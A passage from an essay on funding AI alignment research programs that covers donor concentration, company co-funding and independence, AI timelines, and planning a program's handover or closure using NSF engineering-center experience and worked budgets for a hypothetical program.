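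Open Philanthropy found Kairos only after running the program itself, so Kairos also wasn't a successor named at the outset. On a neglected question, a suitable successor may not exist when the first grant begins, so the first funder may have to help create one. It should then ask the new organization to raise part of its budget from other funders.

### Donors whose wealth depends on AI companies

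AI safety funders may become more numerous and more alike. Stan reported that Berger projects that, if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations."

In another version of the invented program, three new donors each pay a third of its $2 million budget. One worked at Anthropic, another at OpenAI, and the third invested in chip companies. Each gives away a fixed percentage of their shares every year. If AI shares lose half their value, all three gifts fall by half and the program has $1 million. No donor has left or lost interest, and the effective number of funders is still 3.

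A smaller fall in share prices would only reduce these gifts. A delayed listing is a greater danger for a small program, because employees of a private company often can't sell their shares until it goes public. If a market fall postponed both listings by a year, a program that had planned on gifts from both companies' employees could run out of money while its donors held valuable shares they couldn't yet sell.

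One reason to accept this risk is that if AI companies become more valuable because their systems are improving quickly, safety research gets more money when it is most urgent. But share prices can also fall because investors worry about debt or profits, even while the systems keep improving. A program with donors like these should keep its reserves in cash, because AI shares could lose value at the same time as its donations fall.

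Funders can also share opinions. If three foundations rely on the same few advisers, a change in those advisers' view of a research direction could end all three grants. A public agency, a university and a donor with no AI investments would be a safer combination than three AI investors, even if the agency is slower and the university pays only a small part.

### Terms for the invented program

Suppose three funders agree to pay the invented program's $8 million in shares of 50, 25 and 25 percent. The lead funder provides $1 million a year and the others $500,000 each. They also agree that if one leaves, the other two will raise their payments by 20 percent for a year:

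| Who leaves | Budget without the agreement | Budget with it |
|---|---|---|
| One of the smaller funders | $1.5 million | $1.8 million |
| The lead funder | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

The program would then lose about one researcher for a year if a smaller funder withdrew. Losing the lead funder would still be a disaster, leaving enough money for five researchers and one other staff member. Equal shares would reduce that danger, but no funder would have an obvious duty to organize the others.

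The lead funder can investigate the program on behalf of all three funders, and the program can write them a single annual report. This makes a small grant much less work to oversee. However, if the lead funder misjudges the work, the others will probably make the same mistake, so one of the other funders should choose the outside reviewers.

A successor can join the agreement too. It might promise $1 million a year for years five and six if a review in month 30 is favorable. This helps the staff far more than a letter expressing interest, because they learn the decision 18 months before their salaries end. A cautious successor will refuse to sign so early, so the first funder learns in month 1 that it has no successor yet.

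### Company money and independent research

AI companies have money, computing power and a responsibility for the risks of their products. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that outside teams should pursue theories and approaches that don't fit any one company's plans, because today's main methods may fail on more capable systems. OpenAI concentrates its own work on research that needs its most advanced models and a lot of computing power. If this division of labor is right, refusing companies' money would reduce the research they are least likely to do themselves.

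The objection to co-funding by a company is that researchers may avoid offending it. Even if the company demands nothing, a program leader who needs it to renew the funding can withhold an embarrassing result without outsiders knowing. The danger is greatest for groups that test the company's models. It is smaller for mathematicians proving theorems about learning, though they too might hesitate to conclude that the company's whole approach can't work.

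OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project has several safeguards. OpenAI gave the money to a fund run by a government body, so no single team depends on it. OpenAI stated that its contribution would not influence the selection process and would pay for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. At the fund's average of £450,000 a project, OpenAI's £5.6 million covers about 12 of the 60 projects. AISI's guidance, written before OpenAI joined, let each funder score applications. The fund could bar companies from scoring in a future round.

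If OpenAI instead paid 21 percent of the hypothetical program's budget directly, it would provide $420,000 a year, the salaries of two researchers. Everyone on the team would know that OpenAI could stop paying those salaries.

Companies that play no part in selecting projects can still influence a field by choosing which funds to support. The AI Safety Fund asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents and synthetic content. These are reasonable subjects, but they are close to problems that companies already need to solve. If most company money went to such funds, more researchers would work on those problems and fewer on questions that companies find irrelevant or unwelcome, even if every grant were awarded fairly.

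METR refuses donations from AI company employees, which makes sense for an organization that evaluates those companies' models. A small alignment program may need company money too much to adopt the same rule. It could accept the money through a pooled fund, keep the company's share small enough that the program would survive losing it, and insist on the right to publish without the company's approval.

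## Planning the handover or closure from the first year

Planning a handover takes money and attention now to keep research going later. It is worth the trouble only if four premises hold:

1. The research will still matter after the grant ends.
2. Later funders may drop it for reasons unrelated to its merit.
3. The chosen arrangement will preserve the research as well as the organization.
4. Planning costs less than letting the program lapse and rebuilding it later.

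There are good reasons to doubt all four.

### If transformative AI comes soon

Coefficient Giving reports that many experts now think transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, could arrive within the next few years. If they are right, Coefficient Giving's case for paying now rather than in two years is even stronger, and a funder who spreads $8 million over six years instead of four may be holding some of it back until it is useless.

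How much this matters depends on how quickly the research question will lose its importance, either because someone answers it or because an answer would come too late to help:

| Yearly chance that the question stops mattering | Chance it still matters after 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 74% |
| 15% | 52% | 38% |
| 30% | 24% | 12% |

At 30 percent, the funder should spend nearly everything in the first few years, but at 5 percent it has good reason to think about year six and beyond.

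Forecasters disagree so much that any of these rows could be right. *Broad Timelines*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares two forecasts from 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, put his median date for the full automation of remote work at 2045. Because many experts have moved their forecasts earlier, the lower rows deserve more weight than they once did.

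Coefficient Giving hedges its AI timelines by having one team work on what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while its other AI teams plan for a range of dates. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that delaying some work that is useful in a slower scenario has drawbacks, and that researchers who gather around an urgent problem can move to another if they turn out to have more time.

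Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that long-term research is still valuable even if time is short. AI systems may soon do alignment research themselves, and people could use an unfinished agenda to direct them to a question. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. Nikola Jurkovic commented that preparing work for AI agents to finish in a couple of years calls for somewhat different priorities from ordinary long-term research.

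For a seeded program, those priorities would probably include recording failed approaches, building tests that distinguish real solutions from bad ones, and stating open problems precisely enough for a newcomer to start on them. This work costs far less than an endowed chair and would help human successors too. It won't help much if the program mainly produces judgment that its members can't write down, or if nobody can trust the AI systems capable of finishing the work.

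### When a refusal is a fair verdict

Good research can lose its funding just because a budget shrinks. NIH issued 12,588 grants in 2025, down from an average of 16,099 a year over the previous decade, according to *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF. The drop affected almost every area of biology and medicine, so it is hard to see it as a judgment on any one of them.

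NSF's materials research centers had similar trouble. According to *The NSF MRSEC program* (2025), budget uncertainty led the agency to revise the expected number of awards after teams had submitted preliminary proposals. NSF usually makes 8 to 10 awards, but in 2026 it funded six centers with $108 million, according to its *Building the future, atom by atom*. At least two more teams would probably have won in a normal round.

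AI safety is short of grantmakers. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have directed usually go unspent for another year.

But funders are sometimes right to refuse further support. According to the ERC Association, all the engineering centers that applied to NSF for a second award in 1994 lost, mainly because new teams proposed work in emerging fields. NSF's staff were reluctant to pay a center to "plow the same ground it had plowed" for a decade. A funder that starts programs on neglected questions should sympathize, since it also prefers to fund new work.

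The reason for a refusal is therefore more informative than the refusal itself. A refusal from a funder that never read the proposal is not evidence about the quality of the research. If three people who understand the work and have enough money to fund it would all rather fund something else, the program should probably close. The program's leader can ask each funder that refuses whether anyone read the technical work, and pass the answers to the program's reviewers. Some funders will give only vague reasons, so the leader will learn more from funders who already know the team.

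### Keeping the question as well as the organization

Institutions tend to drift toward whatever their current funders will pay for. According to the ERC Association's *Graduation and Sustainability Strategies*, the short, applied projects that engineering centers took on after losing NSF money might not suit a doctoral dissertation. Williams and Lewis describe a 2000 study by the research contractor SRI International, which suggested that strong industrial support could even make a center less likely to survive in its original form. An alignment program that came to depend on AI companies might likewise end up testing commercial models.

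Centers can survive without drifting, though. Williams and Lewis compared the ten centers that seemed most successful with the eight that had the most difficulty. Eight of the ten successful centers had planned to continue in their original form, compared with three of the eight struggling ones. One center changed direction, found this unproductive, returned to its core strengths and became stable. Causation may run the other way, because a strong center can stay as it is while a weak one takes any work it can get. Still, these results give a program little reason to abandon its subject before it has to.

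Restricted grants and university posts in a named subject can limit drift from the original question, but a funder shouldn't try to prevent it entirely, because researchers who find that the question was a mistake should move on.

### What planning costs, and when it pays

Planning takes time away from research. Williams and Lewis report that after NSF funding ended, leaders and core faculty at engineering centers had to spend much more time seeking money and less on research and teaching. The University of Maryland's Institute for Systems Research, one of the successful centers, says that reminding its university of the institute's worth is a never-ending task.

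Suppose the leader of the hypothetical program spends a fifth of their time on the handover for four years, which costs $160,000 in salary. Lawyers cost $60,000, and other staff time and travel cost $80,000. The total is $300,000, or about 4 percent of the grant. The program loses more than this if the leader is also its best researcher.

Rebuilding is expensive because the old team may be gone. In the study of late NIH renewals by Tham and colleagues, people who appeared to have left the United States for good were about 90 percent less likely to publish. A funder who returns two years later will probably have to train new people. If the new people need a year to learn what the old team knew, rebuilding costs about $2 million.

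The four premises fit into one rough test. Planning is worth its cost if

p × q × s × R > C

where p is the chance that the research will still matter, q is the chance that it would otherwise lose its funding for bad reasons, s is the chance that the arrangement would preserve it, R is the cost of rebuilding and C is the cost of planning. Suppose q is 50 percent and s is 60 percent. With the three chances of still mattering after four years in the table above, planning is worth about $490,000, $310,000 or $140,000, against a cost of $300,000. It is a good investment in the first case, roughly breaks even in the second and wastes money in the third.

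These inputs are guesses, and the test leaves out the value of research lost during a gap. Including it would favor planning. But the test shows that the case for a handover can fail even when each premise is fairly plausible, because all of them have to hold at once.

The argument best fits a program whose question will take longer than one grant to answer, whose knowledge is mostly in a few people's heads, and whose work no company would do anyway. A mathematical theory of how AI systems learn could qualify. A program that tests particular models fits poorly because its results may go out of date when the next model is released. Its funder should spend the money quickly, publish the results and close it. Training programs fall in between, since a new team can reuse old course materials but will have to find new mentors.

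### Criteria for continuing, merging or closing

NSF wrote criteria describing excellent to poor performance on each feature it required of its engineering centers. Teams of outside experts from universities and industry visited the centers and judged them. According to the ERC Association's history, NSF held each renewal review two years before the current award ended so that a center that failed could shrink gradually. The agency still uses a version of this system. Under NSF's *Gen-4 Engineering Research Centers* (2024), a center first gets five years of funding and must pass a review to get five more.

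The funder of the invented program could agree on these criteria with the team before making the first payment:

| What reviewers find in month 18 | Decision |
|---|---|
| The question still matters and the team has learned something others can use | Continue |
| The question matters, but the team needs computing, model access or management that another group has | Merge |
| The question matters, but the team has made no useful progress and no suitable partner exists | Close, and offer the remaining money to another team |
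| Someone has answered the question, or it rested on a mistake | Close and publish what the team learned |

Setting the criteria early matters because it is easier to be strict about a program that doesn't exist yet. By month 18, the funder knows the staff personally, and the team can usually name a major result it expects within six months. Reviewers can ask whether they would start the program today, knowing what it has found, so that they don't treat the money already spent as a reason to continue.

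The criteria should stay fixed unless both sides agree to change them. Directors of former engineering centers listed constantly changing reporting guidelines among the worst parts of working under NSF.

A lack of other funders is not a good reason to close the program in month 18, when few people outside it will have seen the work. It is a stronger reason by month 48. If informed funders have had four years to look at the work and none will fund any of it, the first funder should continue alone only if it can explain what the others have missed.

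The program's leader can't be the judge of whether to hand it over or close it, because closure would put the leader out of a job. The first funder's program officer is also a poor choice, since closing the program may look like admitting a mistake. A panel of three outsiders would be better. One should know the technical work, one should be skeptical of the research direction, and one should come from an organization that might host or fund the program later. The team should be able to respond in writing to the panel's draft report. The first funder then decides and publishes its reasons.

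Independent reviewers will be hard to find on a neglected question. The few people who understand it may be the team's friends, former colleagues, or competitors for the same grants. A mathematician or computer scientist from a neighboring field, paid for two weeks of careful reading, may judge the work better than an expert with a stake in the result.

### An orderly closure

The funder should set aside money at the start to close the program properly. For the original team of ten, three months of severance pay would cost $475,000. Paying it only to people who stay until the closing date gives staff a reason to stay and finish their papers. They should learn the closing date and the severance amount on the same day, at least six months in advance.

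The grant agreement must allow these uses. NSF doesn't give its newest engineering centers "no-cost extensions," which let a grantee spend leftover money after a grant's end date. A program under that rule would have to pay severance and finish the archive before the grant ends. A private funder can allow another six months.

The archive should contain the code, data and trained models, along with a plain account of what failed and which problems remain open. If a fiscal sponsor owns this material, it has to sign a license before the project closes. The team should put one copy in a public repository and another in a university library. Some alignment results could help people misuse AI systems. An organization with good security should hold those results and name a person to decide who can see them.

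Most archives have gaps that their makers don't notice because they already know how everything works. Before the staff leave, the program could find these gaps by paying an outsider to repeat its main experiment using only the archive. Three months of archiving by one researcher costs $50,000 in salary.

Students need protection for longer than anyone else. A doctorate may take five years or more, so even a student who starts when the program does could still be enrolled when a four-year grant ends. When NSF reduced payments to a center, the remaining money went first to letting graduate students finish their dissertations. An alignment program with students should give each one a second supervisor in a permanent university post from the start, and the funder should guarantee their stipends until they submit. At $60,000 a year, a student with two years left would cost $120,000.

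### NSF's planning timetable

The ERC Association advises centers with ten years of NSF funding to start serious planning no later than year three and to have a business plan by year five. In a separate chapter of its handbook, the association advises them to ask for permanent funding in years four to six, while the university and companies are still excited about the center, because that enthusiasm may have faded by year ten.

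Universities also move slowly. Negotiating a permanent place in one can take a year or more, and the center may have to start again when a dean or provost leaves. The handbook recommends getting every agreement in writing. Even teaching takes time to transfer. A center at Georgia Tech ran two new courses at its own expense for about two years, then waited a little over a year for the departments to make them permanent. It finished the transfer before its NSF money ended, and the university still offers the courses.

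An early request can win permanent funding. Around the time of its sixth-year renewal, Maryland's center secured a permanent $600,000 a year from the state legislature. When NSF later turned down its bid for more money, the university's provost added $200,000 a year for about four years. The University of Colorado gave its center no support and kept the royalties from the center's inventions, and the center disbanded. Even with permanent funding, the Maryland institute often bears a larger share of cuts than the departments around it.

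Many centers did not follow this timetable. In the survey by Williams and Lewis, about half had started planning by year six, while more than a third had waited until the last two or three years of funding. Most centers in the survey survived, so late planning isn't always fatal. The advice comes from people with long experience of running centers, but nobody has tested whether following it improves a center's chances of survival.

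Universities take just as long to negotiate and hire for a short program as for a long one, so a program with four years of funding can't just shrink the timetable in proportion. If it did, it would start planning by month 14, have a plan by month 24 and ask for permanent money between months 15 and 29.

Suppose the program starts in September and a university post is meant to begin as its grant ends. The department has to advertise the post a year ahead, in month 37. If talks about the post take a year, they have to start by month 25, or by month 13 to leave time for a second search if the first fails. Even month 13 is too late for a salary bridge, because the post would begin just as the first grant ran out, leaving no money for the funder's share. The talks therefore have to start in month 1, before the program has any results.

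### A combined plan for the invented program

This version of the program starts on September 1, so its years match the academic calendar. It uses four arrangements together:

- The first funder pays $8 million over six years, in full for two years and then on a falling schedule.
- A second funder agrees before the start to pay $500,000 a year in years three to six, if the review in month 18 is favorable.
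- A fiscal sponsor employs the team for an 8 percent fee.
- Three universities each create one permanent post with a five-year salary bridge. The first funder pays its share, $600,000 for each post, directly to the universities.

The sponsor's fee uses up most of one salary, so the program hires seven researchers instead of eight.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before month 1 | Both funders sign their agreements and publish the payment schedule and review criteria. The sponsor accepts terms for a later exit |
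| Months 1–12 | The first funder and the program's leader negotiate with about six departments and sign with three |
| Month 13 | The three departments advertise their posts |
| Month 18 | The outside panel reports, and the first funder decides whether to continue, merge or close |
| Month 25 | Three researchers move to university posts. The first funder's payments start to fall and the second funder's begin |
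| Month 48 | The panel reviews the program again, and the team starts applying for money for year seven |
| Month 60 | The second funder says whether it will pay beyond year six |
| Month 72 | The sponsored team closes or continues on new money |

The sponsor employs an average of five researchers in the first year, while the program is still hiring, and seven in the second. After three of them move to universities, it employs four in years three and four, three in year five and two in year six. The program doesn't replace people who leave, and one of its two administrators goes before year six. The yearly budget, in thousands of dollars, is:

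| Year | First funder | Second funder | Sponsored team and fee | University posts | Total cost | Reserve at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0 | 1,560 | 0 | 1,560 | 440 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0 | 1,960 | 0 | 1,960 | 480 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 500 | 1,320 | 600 | 1,920 | 660 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 500 | 1,298 | 480 | 1,778 | 582 |
| 5 | 800 | 500 | 1,075 | 360 | 1,435 | 447 |
| 6 | 400 | 500 | 693 | 360 | 1,053 | 294 |
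| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 7,906 | 1,800 | 9,706 | |

The year-six payment for university posts includes the last installment, due in year seven. The table excludes the universities' own shares, which come to $720,000 by the end of year six and $600,000 a year from year eight. Like the program's earlier budgets, this one leaves out computing, pay rises and university overhead.

Most of the reserve is money left unspent because hiring is slow in the first year. The program saves it instead of spending it on extra projects, much as one engineering center saved industrial membership fees from its early years to use after NSF funding ended. At the end of every year, the reserve covers at least three months' pay for everyone the sponsor employs.

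After month 72, three researchers have permanent jobs in which they can continue the work. Keeping the other two, their administrator and the workshops would cost about $700,000 a year. If nobody provides that money, the reserve pays for an orderly closure.

Under the plan, the first funder has to promise $1.8 million for the university posts before the panel reports in month 18, because a department won't advertise a permanent job that a grant review could cancel. If the panel recommends closing, the team stops in month 24 and the reserve covers $425,000 in severance and $55,000 for the archive. By the end of the bridges, the first funder will have spent $5.8 million, and three professors may be working on a question it no longer wants to support.

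The program's own researchers may also fail to win the posts, because universities normally fill them by open competition. If an outsider wins one, another researcher will work on the question, but a team member who expected to take the post will still need a salary.

### If a university search fails

Suppose one of the three departments can't agree on a candidate. The first funder lets the program use that post's bridge money to keep the researcher at the sponsor. By month 72, this costs $248,000 more than planned, because no university takes over part of the salary and the sponsor charges its fee on the redirected money. The reserve still covers three months' pay at the end of year five, but only $46,000 would be left a year later. So the researcher has about three years to find another post, enough for two more rounds of university hiring.

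If the department tries again and fills the post a year late, the delay costs about $200,000. The program can afford this and still cover severance if it cancels the workshops in its final year.

Three failed searches would be much worse. A cut in federal research funding, for example, could freeze hiring at all three universities at once. If the sponsor kept all three researchers, the reserve would run out near the end of year five. The program should start cutting jobs or look for a merger in year four, while it can still pay severance.

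### If the second funder withdraws

Now suppose all three university hires succeed, but the second funder leaves just before its payment for year four. The three professors keep their jobs because the first funder pays the universities directly, but the sponsored team loses $500,000 a year.

If the team carries on as planned and hopes for a new donor, it runs out of money around month 54 with nothing left for severance. If it cancels the workshops at once and gives two researchers and one administrator six months' notice, the other two researchers and their administrator can work until about month 65 and then receive three months' pay. Acting early gives those who stay 11 more months of work, but it ends three jobs that a new donor might have saved.

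The second funder's agreement should therefore require 12 months' notice of withdrawal. The program would then receive one more payment of $500,000, which is more than it saves in a year by letting two researchers go.
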